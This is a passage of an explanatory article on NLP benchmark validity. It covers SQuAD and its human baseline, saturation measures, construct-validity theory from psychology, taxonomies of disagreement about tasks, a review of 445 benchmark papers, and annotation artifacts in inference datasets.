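# Benchmark validity and impressions of progress in natural language processing

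## From a test score to a belief about progress

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds systems to handle human language, for example to translate it, summarise it or answer questions about it. Researchers increasingly report progress as rising scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems. Journalists, managers and officials then use the same scores, often without knowing much about the tests. Some researchers argue that people's impressions of how far the technology has come no longer match what the tests can show. Judging that argument requires knowing what a benchmark is and how many steps lie between a score and a belief about progress.

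### What a benchmark consists of

*It Takes Two to Tango* (Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues, 2023) describes a benchmark as having three parts: a task format, a dataset of inputs with correct outputs, and a metric that turns a system's outputs into a number. A "task" here is a language-related skill, such as translation or question answering. A benchmark is one attempt to test that skill, and a task often has several benchmarks.

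The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *SQuAD* (2016), is a good example. One item has a short Wikipedia passage about the weather, which states that precipitation "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the accepted answer is "gravity". Systems must answer with a stretch of text from the passage, so the passage always contains the answer. Paid crowdworkers wrote the dataset's 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 articles. Four fifths of the articles are used for training systems, a tenth for checking them during development and a tenth for the official test.

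SQuAD has two metrics. Exact match is the percentage of questions on which the system's answer is identical to an accepted one, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. Precision P is the share of the system's words that appear in the accepted answer, recall R is the share of the accepted answer's words that the system produced, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R). If the accepted answer is "gravity", a system that answers "under gravity" has P = 1/2 and R = 1, so it gets an F1 of 0.67 and an exact match of zero. When a question has several accepted answers, the closest one counts, and the final score is the average over all questions.

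Rajpurkar and colleagues also measured human performance for comparison. Each test question had at least three crowdworker answers, so they scored the second answer against the others. This gave 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most of the shortfall came from trivial differences, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". The "human performance" figure therefore measures agreement among crowdworkers, and even a perfect reader would probably score below 100%.

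### Leaderboards, the state of the art and saturation

A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by score. Teams enter SQuAD's leaderboard by submitting their code, which Stanford runs on a test set the teams never see. Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang (2017), in *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab*, counted more than 17 industry and academic teams in the first ten months.

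The "state of the art" on a benchmark is the best score so far on that one test, though the phrase sounds like a judgment of the technology as a whole. On Stanford University's leaderboard for SQuAD 1.1, the top entry is a system from LG AI Research, dated July 2021, which scored 90.622 on exact match and 95.719 on F1. The human scores are 82.304 and 91.221.

A benchmark is saturated when the top systems all score so high that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) require that the top systems be statistically indistinguishable and that their scores be close to the highest the benchmark allows. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated. Neither condition depends on human performance, because systems can pass the human score and still differ measurably from one another.

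To measure this they take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅ and compare the gap with the noise one would expect from a test of limited size:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ]

The saturation index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to the noise. They set m, the "effective" number of test items, to the square root of the real number so that a few very large test sets do not dominate the results. Of the 60 benchmarks they examined, 29 scored 0.7 or higher.

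SQuAD 1.1 shows how much that square root affects the index. Its five best exact-match scores range from 89.6 to 90.6, on roughly 10,000 test questions. With the square root, m is 100 and the index is about 0.95, or "very high" saturation, but without it, m is 10,000 and the index is about 0.005, or "very low". Akhtar and colleagues report that the order of the benchmarks hardly changes between the two settings (a rank correlation of 0.92), but that only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same band, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the count of 29.

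Benchmarks can saturate quickly. According to *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking*, a survey of the field from the early 2020s, systems took more than 15 years to pass human scores on some classic benchmarks but only about a year on SQuAD 2.0, a harder version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions. This is not bad in itself, since saturating a valid benchmark means that systems have learned to do the task. But if the benchmark was not a valid test of the task, saturation means only that we can learn nothing more from it.

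### The chain of inference

It takes four inferences to get from a test score to a person's belief about progress in the field. The first is from a score on particular test items to performance on the task, the second from performance on the task to having a capability, the third from the capability to the field's progress, and the fourth from that progress to a person's impression of it. In one episode in January 2018, people made all four within a few days.

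Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, had entered a system that scored 82.440 on exact match, just above the human score of 82.304. On F1 it was behind, with 88.607 against 91.221. The lead on exact match was about 0.14 of a percentage point, while the standard error of such a difference is about half a point. Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), a Bloomberg story, reported that the system answered more than 100,000 questions, but that is the size of the whole dataset, including the training material. So even the first inference, from these scores to reading better than people, was shaky. The scores supported the claim that the system was about level with crowdworkers on exact match and behind them on F1.

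The second inference, from task to capability, is harder to notice because both are called "reading comprehension". Researchers call an abstract quality like this a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about that construct. *Targeting the Benchmark* (2020) argues that a benchmark task is valuable only for its connection to some capability of language users. It also notes that someone taking an intelligence test already functions in the world, whereas an NLP benchmark usually supplies the training material as well as the test, like a school that prepares its pupils for one test and nothing else. A high score may then reflect the preparation more than the capability.

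Alibaba went straight from a test score to a claim about reading ability. In *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, published on the company's news site, Alizila, its chief scientist for NLP, Luo Si, hailed "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension". Two weeks later, *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018), by the British fact-checkers Full Fact, challenged the claim. It noted that a system can answer any SQuAD question with one cut and paste, and that the crowdworkers behind the human score had about 24 seconds per answer and were paid about six cents for each. Full Fact quoted Yoav Goldberg, an NLP researcher at Bar-Ilan University, who explained that the human evaluation was meant to check the quality of the dataset, not people's abilities. One of SQuAD's creators had told the Verge that "even elementary school reading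 comprehensions are harder".

The third inference is from progress on a few capabilities to progress in the whole field. *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* notes that the 2021 edition of the AI Index, an annual report on the state of artificial intelligence, used SQuAD and SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, as a proxy for overall progress in NLP. Showing that progress as a single line on a chart requires a proxy of some kind, but any flaws in the two tests then affect the line as well.

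The last step is the impression, which is what a person believes about how far systems have come. Fortune's headline and CNN's statement that "computers are getting better than humans at reading" are claims of progress, not impressions. The 2018 episode is good evidence that a small difference in scores can lead to strong claims, but nobody asked readers what they concluded, so it doesn't show how many people believed them.

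### The thesis as stated in 2023

Subramonian and colleagues write in section 5.3 of their paper that impressions of progress in NLP "may be disconnected from the validity of the benchmarks" on which people base claims of progress, and they add "especially for nonpractitioners". They use "practitioners" to mean researchers, applied scientists and engineers with experience of NLP tasks or of evaluating NLP systems, so a nonpractitioner is anyone else who forms a view of the technology.

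The claim is worded cautiously and supported by a citation. The paper's own survey covered 46 practitioners and no outsiders, so it could not have shown that the problem is worse outside the field. Among those practitioners, people who rated a task's benchmarks more highly also tended to see more progress on the task. The sentence about disconnection directly follows that finding, opens with "In reality", and cites an earlier paper.

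That paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), discusses BERT, GPT-3 and other language models of the time. It argues that researchers and others "mistake LM-driven performance gains for actual natural language understanding" (LM stands for language model). In support, it cites experiments in which researchers removed accidental cues from test data and exposed systems that had relied on them. It also makes the theoretical argument that language pairs form with meaning, and a model trained on text sees only the form. Both arguments concern what the systems do. Bender and colleagues did not survey anyone's beliefs, so the claim about the public comes from an argument about what people are likely to think.

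Their paper also offers an explanation of the public's mistake that doesn't involve benchmarks. People assume that whoever wrote a fluent text meant something by it, so they credit a model with understanding because it writes fluently.

### Five premises

A single sentence leaves most of an argument unstated. Written out in full, the case for disconnection needs these premises:

1. People form their impressions of progress largely from benchmark results.
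2. A benchmark result supports a claim only so far as the benchmark is valid for that claim.
3. Many prominent benchmarks are not valid for the claims that people make from them.
4. People do not discount for this.
5. Incentives keep the gap open.

The conclusion follows from the first four. The fifth explains why the gap would last, but a gap could exist without it, through ignorance alone. Subramonian and colleagues hint at the fifth when they say that claims of progress shape the field's social and academic capital.

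Only premise 2 needs no data, because it follows from what it means for something to be evidence. A critic can accept it and still reject the argument.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim about where beliefs come from. Testing it would require asking people what they base their views on, or showing some of them a benchmark result and seeing whether their views change. The premise is plausible for researchers in the field. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), an interview study of NLP researchers, reports that its participants saw benchmark improvements as the only results that were "self-justifying to reviewers". One participant named 2020 as the time when "classification was solved". The premise looks weaker for outsiders, who can try a chatbot themselves, and the second explanation in Bender and colleagues also counts against it. If most people judge progress by using the systems,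 the validity of benchmarks has little to do with whether their impressions are right.

Testing premise 3 would mean collecting the claims that people make from prominent benchmarks and checking whether each benchmark supports the claims based on it. The checking is empirical, but what counts as support is partly a matter of judgement, because SQuAD may be a good test of finding answers in a paragraph and a poor test of reading. A list of flawed benchmarks would not establish the premise, and neither would a count of saturated ones, since a saturated benchmark can still be valid.

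Premise 4 is the hardest to test because it requires measuring beliefs and validity together. A direct experiment would show two groups the same score, tell one of them about a serious flaw in the test, and compare their estimates of what the system can do. A survey could compare impressions across tasks whose benchmarks differ in quality. Some people do discount scores from benchmarks they consider weak. Full Fact did so in public, and participants in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* complained that many benchmarks reflect tasks that "aren't that useful in the world". But Full Fact is a fact-checker and the participants are specialists, and the premise matters most for people who are neither.

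Premise 5 is causal, so its defenders need to show that stronger claims bring more publications, funding or attention, and that people make such claims partly for that reason. Akhtar and colleagues write that benchmark scores increasingly shape investment, marketing and policy. They state this as context and did not measure it, but if it is true, the stakes are high enough for incentives to influence what people claim.

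The conclusion is about what people are justified in believing. An invalid test is equally poor evidence of ability and inability, so a system might be as capable as the headlines claimed even if the benchmark doesn't show it.

### Two senses of disconnection

"Disconnected" can mean two things. For each task, let w be the amount of progress that valid evidence warrants and i a person's impression of that progress. Impressions are biased if i differs from w on average, so that people systematically overestimate or underestimate progress. They are insensitive if i does not vary with w, so that people believe the same thing whether the evidence is strong or weak. A person's impressions can be both biased and insensitive.

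The invented figures below separate them. Suppose systems score equally high on the benchmarks for all four tasks, so that only a benchmark's validity affects what we can conclude from its score. Progress is measured on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Task | Validity of benchmark | Progress warranted (w) | Impression of Ana | Impression of Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | High | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Question answering | Fair | 6 | 8 | 5 |
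| Summarisation | Low | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Sentiment analysis | Very low | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Ana is biased, rating every task two points too high, but her impressions correlate perfectly with what the evidence warrants, so she knows which results deserve more trust. Ben has no overall bias, since his average of 5 matches the average of the warranted figures, but he is insensitive, underrating translation by three points and overrating sentiment analysis by three. Both have an average absolute error of two points.

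A study of correlations alone would miss Ana's error, and a study of averages alone would miss Ben's. Ana could correct hers by subtracting two from all her numbers, but Ben would have to learn something about each benchmark.

The 2023 passage seems to contain both ideas. Its phrase about impressions "disconnected from the validity" of benchmarks most naturally describes Ben's impressions. Its later advice that practitioners should not overhype their models is aimed at people like Ana. The association in the survey is relevant only to Ben's problem, and only indirectly, because Subramonian and colleagues compared impressions of progress with respondents' own opinions of the benchmarks, not with an independent check of the benchmarks' validity.

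## What it means for a benchmark to measure what it names

NLP researchers have mostly borrowed their standard for judging a benchmark's validity from psychology, where people have argued for seventy years about how to tell whether a test measures the trait it names, such as intelligence or anxiety.

### Construct validity in psychology

Some tests are easy to check. An employer who gives applicants a block puzzle only cares whether the scores predict job performance, which a correlation can show. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with the harder case, in which nothing observable can serve as the right answer. For example, nobody can look up a person's true level of anxiety and compare it with a test score. Cronbach and Meehl had both served on the American Psychological Association committee that introduced the term "construct validity" for this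 situation.

They imagine a test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. As a statement about sweating, this needs no interpretation. But if someone says that X measures proneness to anxiety, there are other possible explanations. For example, X could measure how much students care about academic success. So the investigator collects more evidence. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, as one would expect of an anxiety test. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes the academic explanation unlikely.

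Cronbach and Meehl call the expected relationships a "nomological network", the system of laws that connects a construct to other constructs and to observable things. The network gives the construct its meaning, and a test has construct validity to the extent that its scores match the network's predictions. If the results keep contradicting those predictions, the test's author has to give up the claim that the test measures the construct or change the theory.

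This kind of validity comes in degrees, and we can sometimes put rough limits on it. Suppose a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge. Then at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that takes some creativity to solve, Cronbach and Meehl tentatively put the share that does reflect creativity at 0.60² = 36% or more. That share would then lie between 36% and 84%.

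Forty years later Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test itself, so the same SQuAD score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. Messick also described two ways for an interpretation to fail. The test may leave out part of the construct ("construct underrepresentation"), or factors outside the construct may affect the scores ("construct-irrelevant variance"). Irrelevant factors can make a test too hard, as when poor readers fail a history test because of its difficult prose, or too easy, as when the wording of a question gives away the answer. Messick thought both problems affect every test, so what matters is how severe they are.

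### Six kinds of validity, with examples from NLP

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought these ideas to computing. It focuses on systems that affect people's lives, such as the software that selects patients for extra care in the American health system. The software's designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs and used the cost of care as a stand-in. But Black patients had less access to care, so they cost less than white patients with the same needs, and only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black. Jacobs and Wallach think computer scientists often miss such problems because they treat a construct (here, need) and its operationalisation (cost) as the same thing.

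They divide construct validity into seven aspects. The table covers six of them, with examples mostly from Subramonian and colleagues, who applied the scheme to language benchmarks.

| Kind of validity | What to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the data and the scores look plausible? | Question-answering datasets often contain wrong or incomplete answers. |
| Content or substantive | Does the test cover what belongs to the construct, and only that? | Translation tests often leave out the surrounding sentences that a translator would need. |
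| Discriminant | Do the scores partly reflect something else? | Systems with very high scores on inference tests failed on a special test set where shortcuts based on sentence structure do not work. |
| Convergent | Do the scores agree with other measures that people have good reason to trust? | BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with a reference translation, often disagrees with human judges. |
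| Predictive | Do the scores predict related things outside the test? | A reading-comprehension score would have this validity if it predicted how well a system answers employees' questions about a company handbook. |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the scores? | Sentiment benchmarks can entrench one culture's idea of how people express emotion. |

The seventh, hypothesis validity, is the extent to which scores support interesting hypotheses about the construct. Jacobs and Wallach admit that it is hard to separate from predictive validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) has since applied their scheme to language models that grade the output of other models.

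Predictive validity requires a score to predict something outside the test. It is easily confused with performance on unseen test items, which NLP researchers routinely measure. SQuAD's hidden test questions come from the same sort of crowdworkers and Wikipedia articles as its training questions, so a good score shows that a system has learned to answer SQuAD questions. Evidence of convergent validity can also mislead, because two measures with the same flaw will agree with each other. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of scores for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Many use arrests as a proxy for crimes, so they would agree even where arrests are misleading.

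Messick counts harm against a test's validity only if it results from a flaw in the measurement, and regards harm from an accurate score as a problem of social policy. Jacobs and Wallach go further, saying that people should not use measurements whose results would compromise values they want to uphold. Messick's narrower view is mostly enough for judging evidence of progress. But using a benchmark can change people's idea of the construct. Subramonian and colleagues suggest that SQuAD shifted researchers' idea of question answering from searching for information to reading comprehension. After such a shift, the benchmark will look more valid even though it has not improved.

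### Disagreeing about the task and about the test

GSM8K is a benchmark of mathematics word problems. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, break it down into a phenomenon (multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task (answering grade-school word problems) and a metric (exact match with the correct answer). One critic might dispute the concept, arguing that solving school problems is not what reasoning means. Another might accept the concept but dispute the measurement, because exact match gives no credit for sound working with a slip at the end.

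Political scientists often need this distinction because people who measure democracy rarely agree on what democracy is. Robert Adcock and David Collier argued in 2001 that researchers should settle on a specific definition before asking whether a measure is valid, and treat disputes about the broader concept separately. Subramonian and colleagues build on their work.

The first half of their taxonomy is disagreement about the task itself, or its conceptualisation. People can disagree about:

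- The capabilities that the task involves. Some researchers start from an application and work out what its users need, while others start from an ability that interests them and devise a task that requires it.
- The correct outputs. Whether a translation is adequate is partly subjective, and translating from a language without grammatical gender into one that has it can leave several defensible answers.
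- The acceptable methods. Some researchers expect a system to work out what the pronouns in a passage refer to, and object if it finds the right answer through an accidental pattern in the data.
- Essentially contested constructs that come with the task, such as "understanding".

The philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the term "essentially contested" in the 1950s for concepts like justice, which people generally agree are important but disagree about what they look like in practice. On his account, the parties must also recognise that others contest the concept, and an original example must anchor its meaning. Subramonian and colleagues apply the term to language understanding, sentiment, commonsense knowledge and even being "on par with humans", since benchmark papers often fail to specify which humans. That last use seems too broad. Any definition of an essentially contested concept favours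 one side of the dispute, whereas a sentence saying who took the test would fix most of the vagueness in "on par with humans".

The second half of the taxonomy is disagreement about operationalisation, in which people share a conception of the task but differ over whether the format, data and metric measure it well. For example, researchers who agree that an automatic metric should match human judgement can still disagree about whether BLEU does. Subramonian and colleagues concede that the two kinds of disagreement are hard to tell apart, because it is difficult to be sure that any two people share a conception of the task.

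To show that people conceive of the same task differently, Subramonian and colleagues took the most popular benchmarks for each of eight tasks and listed the capabilities that each benchmark's creators said it tested. The lists for a given task overlapped but often did not match. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because creators may leave out a capability for lack of space, as they acknowledge, and two benchmarks can test different parts of a task that everyone understands in the same way. Some of the coding is also loose. Subramonian and colleagues record that CNN/Daily Mail, a summarisation benchmark, tests for outside knowledge, but the phrase they quote in support is about "using vocabulary unseen in the source document".

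### A sentence pair on which annotators differ

Natural language inference illustrates both halves well. A system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Subramonian and colleagues discuss a pair from MNLI, a well-known benchmark for this task. The premise is "Isn't a woman's body her most personal property?" and the hypothesis is "Isn't a woman's body sacred property?" Three of the five annotators chose entailment and two chose neutral, so the benchmark treats entailment as the correct answer.

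"A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference", which introduced MNLI, lists quantifiers, tense, belief and ambiguity among the things a system must handle. "The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge", which introduced the older inference benchmark RTE, emphasised the needs of applications like question answering and summarisation. Grammar and logic are not enough to judge a sentence pair when the answer depends on what people usually mean by calling something sacred.

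The correct output is also open to dispute. Both sentences are questions, and it isn't obvious that one question can entail another. If we read them as rhetorical questions, they make claims, and someone who thinks that a woman's body is her most personal property may well regard it as sacred. But "sacred" can have a religious meaning, so another reader could accept the first claim and reject the second. *Targeting the Benchmark* cites research by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showing that such disagreements, in which neither reader is mistaken, occur when people annotate inferences. MNLI's creators think that a question entails the set of its possible answers, but they did not say so in their paper.

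Five of the six words in the hypothesis also appear in the premise. A system that answered "entailment" whenever two sentences shared most of their words would get this item right, but many researchers would say that it had not done the task. The MNLI paper presents the benchmark as a test of sentence understanding, but whether even a system with a better method "understands" the sentences depends on one's view of understanding, which is contested.

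Even if everyone settled these questions and agreed that the task is to judge what an ordinary reader would infer, they could still object to the format, which offers three labels and no way to answer "probably", or to the data. An earlier benchmark, SNLI, drew its sentences from a single genre, and MNLI's creators built theirs partly because they considered that inadequate. Subramonian and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the task, but if SNLI's creators also thought that inference should work in every genre, their data was a limited sample of the same task.

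The metric is accuracy against the majority label. On this pair a system gets full marks for "entailment" and nothing for "neutral", although two of the five annotators chose "neutral". If every item split three to two, an annotator picked at random would match the official answer 60% of the time, while a system that always predicted the majority would score 100%. The system would rank above humans on the leaderboard without reading any better than they do. Giving credit in proportion to the votes, with 0.6 for "entailment" and 0.4 for "neutral", would only narrow the gap, since the system would average 60% and the annotator 52%. We can't infer from one pair how common such items are, and the problem disappears where annotators agree.

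### What benchmark makers should write down

Subramonian and colleagues want the creators of a benchmark to answer a set of questions before, during and after building it, and to publish the answers. In condensed form, the questions about the task are:

- Which capabilities do you think the task involves, and why? How do they differ from those that other benchmarks for the task test?
- How might people contest the correct outputs and the acceptable and unacceptable methods? How did you involve the communities concerned? What would count as "solving" the task?
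- Do you define any essentially contested constructs? How did you choose the names of the task and the benchmark, and do those names overclaim?
- How might the benchmark limit progress to one conception of the task? Do you leave room for others?

The questions about measurement are:

- How well does the benchmark measure performance on the task as you conceive it? Which kinds of validity may it lack, and why?
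- If a model did exceptionally well, what could the NLP community conclude?

The last question is the most useful for judging claims of progress. For SQuAD, a fair answer would be that the model can find the answer to a question in a paragraph that is certain to contain it. Journalists could have compared that sentence with Alibaba's 2018 announcement. However, Subramonian and colleagues have not tested whether their questions change anyone's behaviour, and people who want others to adopt their benchmark have a reason to answer generously.

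### From a task to a capability

Defining a task clearly does not show that it tests an interesting capability. In *Targeting the Benchmark*, David Schlangen reconstructs the reasoning that most benchmark papers leave implicit.

A task has a description in words (its intension) and a dataset of examples (its extension), and the examples have to represent the description. Accurate captions for pictures of giraffes are a good dataset for describing giraffes but a poor one for describing images in general. If every capability needed to do a task well is one that competent language users have, then a system that does the task well has some of what it takes to use language, and improvement on the task is progress towards modelling language use.

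A benchmark can measure the capabilities in C_T only if the task requires them. Researchers can challenge the claim that it does by building a system that succeeds without information it should need. For example, systems performed competitively on an early dataset of questions about pictures without seeing the pictures. By itself, such a result counts only against the dataset, and other researchers later built a less biased one for the same task.

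The claim about capabilities must also be specific enough that it could be wrong. "This task requires working out the grammatical structure of a sentence" can be tested, but "answering questions requires the ability to answer questions" is true by definition and therefore useless. Finally, what the model learns must transfer. If it has learned the task and not just the dataset, it should also do well on a second dataset that captures the same task in a different way.

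The first requirement is the most likely to fail. People may need a certain capability to do T because they can't pick up the statistical patterns that would let them do T without it. A machine may be able to pick up those patterns, so evidence that a test works for people is not enough to show that it works for machines.

Schlangen saw enormous progress in scores and real improvement in datasets, but little work on how success at one task relates to success at others, and no theory of how language competence divides into capabilities. Researchers now often test general-purpose models without first training them on the benchmark's own data. These scores are better evidence about the models themselves, provided the test items were not in their training data, but a model may still succeed without the capability a person would need.

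### Can a finite dataset measure general ability?

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that no dataset can measure general ability at something as vague as "language understanding". The title refers to a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum has a room for carrots and a hall for very light things, and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

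In the 1980s, researchers in speech recognition and translation began comparing systems on shared data with an independent scorer, an approach called the Common Task Framework. These early benchmarks tested narrow, practical tasks, so it made sense to ask whether the data resembled the real job. GLUE, a collection of English sentence tests whose leaderboard opened in 2018, kept the competition but replaced the narrow task with "general language understanding". Its creators collected 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then filtered them mainly for practical matters such as licensing and whether systems still had room to improve. They ended up with two kinds of test on single sentences, two on similarity and paraphrase, and four on inference. None tested pragmatics, the study of how context affects what people mean.

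The general argument is that every dataset is finite, specific and tied to a context, while understanding language requires open-ended knowledge of the world. Adding more tests to a benchmark would therefore not make it measure language understanding.

Finiteness alone can't support that conclusion, because opinion polls are finite too. If someone can define a population of questions and draw 1,000 of them at random, a system's score will usually be within about three percentage points of its accuracy on the whole population, however large. Nobody has specified which situations language understanding covers, so nobody can draw a fair sample of them, and GLUE's creators had to ask their colleagues instead. In this form the argument is convincing, and it agrees with Cronbach and Meehl, for whom content validity starts with defining a universe of items.

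A general construct can also be developed from several tests and revised with the evidence, so that no single test has to contain all of it. Cronbach and Meehl describe an investigator who begins with a rough idea of intelligence and seven subtests. Four of them, including vocabulary and arithmetic, correlate with one another, while the other three, including reaction time, do not fit. The investigator decides that intelligence is skill with words, but then finds that a block puzzle with mimed instructions also fits the pattern, so the idea has to change again.

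Similarly, if language models that scored well on one test tended to score well on many different tests, and new tests followed the same pattern, that would be some evidence of a general ability. Bean and colleagues mention that researchers are already exploring factor analysis, a statistical method for finding such patterns. These researchers would have to rule out more mundane explanations, such as shared formats or leaked test items. So Raji and colleagues are right about any single dataset, but they have not shown that a larger body of evidence couldn't measure a general ability.

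### Ranking systems without naming a construct

A researcher who only wants to know which of two systems is better may see no need for a theory of what a benchmark measures. Cronbach and Meehl would partly agree, since the employer's block puzzle is useful without one. Raji and colleagues don't deny that benchmarks are useful. The Common Task Framework let speech researchers evaluate their experiments every hour instead of twice a year, and GLUE gave the first effective demonstration of how good BERT was. *Targeting the Benchmark* sets aside "product tasks" such as translation and search, which are directly valuable to their users.

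But the employer has checked the block scores against job performance. Without such a check, irrelevant factors can put systems in the wrong order. Suppose that system A scores 80, with 12 points from accidental clues in the questions, and system B scores 77, with 4 points from such clues. A leads the leaderboard by three points even though B is ahead, 73 to 68, on the ability itself.

Even a correct ranking supports only comparisons between systems. In January 2021 Microsoft said that its DeBERTa model's result on SuperGLUE, where it had passed the human score, "marks an important milestone toward general AI". This claim about how close systems are to a named ability needs evidence that the test measures that ability. Ranking systems correctly is a good reason to use benchmarks for choosing between methods, but it doesn't justify citing them to show that systems now understand language.

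### Measuring things that people disagree about

Another reply is that other sciences measure contested constructs all the time. Some methodologists insist on a single agreed understanding of a construct before anyone can claim content validity. Others require only that researchers say which understanding they are using. Jacobs and Wallach prefer the second approach as more practical, because many constructs people want to measure, including fairness, are contested.

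Cronbach and Meehl explain why a researcher has to be explicit about what a test is meant to measure. If A uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and B includes repressed hostility, the evidence that persuades B that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade A that it does not. Both can judge the test sensibly as long as its author has defined the word.

A useful measure can also start from a vague concept. At first, people could only judge roughly by touch whether one thing was hotter than another. They noticed that mercury expands as things feel hotter, and then that the thermometer was more consistent than touch. For example, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. The thermometer replaced touch as the standard, although its agreement with touch had first justified it. Later, a theory of moving particles explained why it worked.

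So disagreement about "language understanding" does not make it unmeasurable. But a score supports a claim only under the definition that the benchmark's creators chose. If they define understanding as labelling pairs of English sentences correctly, they can measure it, but a high score doesn't show that a system understands language in general. Raji and colleagues similarly recommend benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks. The comparison with temperature is also limited, because physicists found simple laws connecting their measurements, and so far there is no comparable theory of language abilities. Until there is one, people who use the same word for different abilities can reasonably disagree about how much progress a score shows. Among the benchmark papers that gave a definition, Bean and colleagues found that nearly half of the definitions were contested in this way.

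## How far published benchmarks meet that standard

The third premise in the case for disconnection is that many prominent benchmarks are not valid for the claims people base on them. Researchers have checked this by reading the papers that introduced the benchmarks, to see whether the benchmarks' creators did what validity requires, and by experimenting on the benchmarks, to see what it takes to get a high score.

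### A review of 445 benchmarks

In November 2025, Bean and colleagues published the largest survey of benchmark papers. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and NLP conferences for mentions of benchmarks and language models, which left 2,189. They then used GPT-4o mini, a language model, to screen those for relevance, and 29 expert reviewers read the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each paper, the reviewers recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure (its "phenomenon"), how it did so and what evidence of validity the authors gave.

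Many of these judgements are debatable. Reviewers coded 46 of the papers twice, and their average agreement was .524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, that means giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The figures below are therefore approximate, even though they are given to decimal places.

| Feature of the benchmark or its paper | Share of the 445 |
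|---|---|
| Defines the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Takes its items only from readily accessible datasets | 12.3% |
| Scores answers at least partly by exact match | 81.3% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare systems | 16.0% |
| Presents any evidence of validity | 53.4% |
| Compares results with those of similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
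| Compares results with a human baseline | 32.4% |

The reviewers considered 47.8% of the definitions contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. The low figure for statistical tests matters most for claims of progress, because without an estimate of the noise, nobody can tell whether a system with a slightly higher score is better.

These counts reflect only what authors wrote, and a benchmark can be valid even if its paper never defends it. Some of the 53.4% may have shown very little, because "evidence of validity" includes authors merely suggesting that their design captures what users want. The review also weights obscure and famous benchmarks equally and leaves out those that companies released without peer review, whereas the premise is about prominent benchmarks.

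A benchmark can miss items on Bean and colleagues' checklist and still be judged valid, as their worked example shows. The paper that introduced GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, contains no analysis of models' errors, and the benchmark's creators kept no questions secret. Bean and colleagues still conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school maths questions. They become doubtful only when people extend the result to "logical reasoning".

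### Eight recommendations

The review ends with advice for people who build benchmarks:

1. Define the phenomenon precisely, state what the definition leaves out, and measure its components separately.
2. Measure only that phenomenon. If a test demands a strict output format, for example, check separately whether models can produce the format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use convenient numbers, and a good score on it would not predict performance on large ones.
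4. When reusing an older dataset, explain its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. Prepare for contamination by testing for it and holding some items back.
6. Report sample sizes and uncertainty, and use statistical tests to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors. If models fail for reasons unrelated to the phenomenon, the benchmark needs changing.
8. Justify the whole chain of decisions, from the definition through the task and the metric to the final claim.

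Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every item on their checklist. They suggest publishing the completed checklist as an appendix, with reasons for any skipped items. Most of the advice is meant to prevent specific failures that experiments have already found.

### Shortcuts in the data

The best-known failures come from natural language inference, the task with the labels entailment, contradiction and neutral. To build SNLI and MNLI, researchers showed crowdworkers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. The workers developed habits that left clues to the label. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock, one worker wrote that at least three people were there (entailment), that she was selling the sticks to provide for her family (neutral) and that she was not taking money for them (contradiction).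 Across the dataset, vague wording tends to go with entailment, an added purpose with neutral, and "not" or "nobody" with contradiction. Researchers call these accidental clues annotation artifacts.

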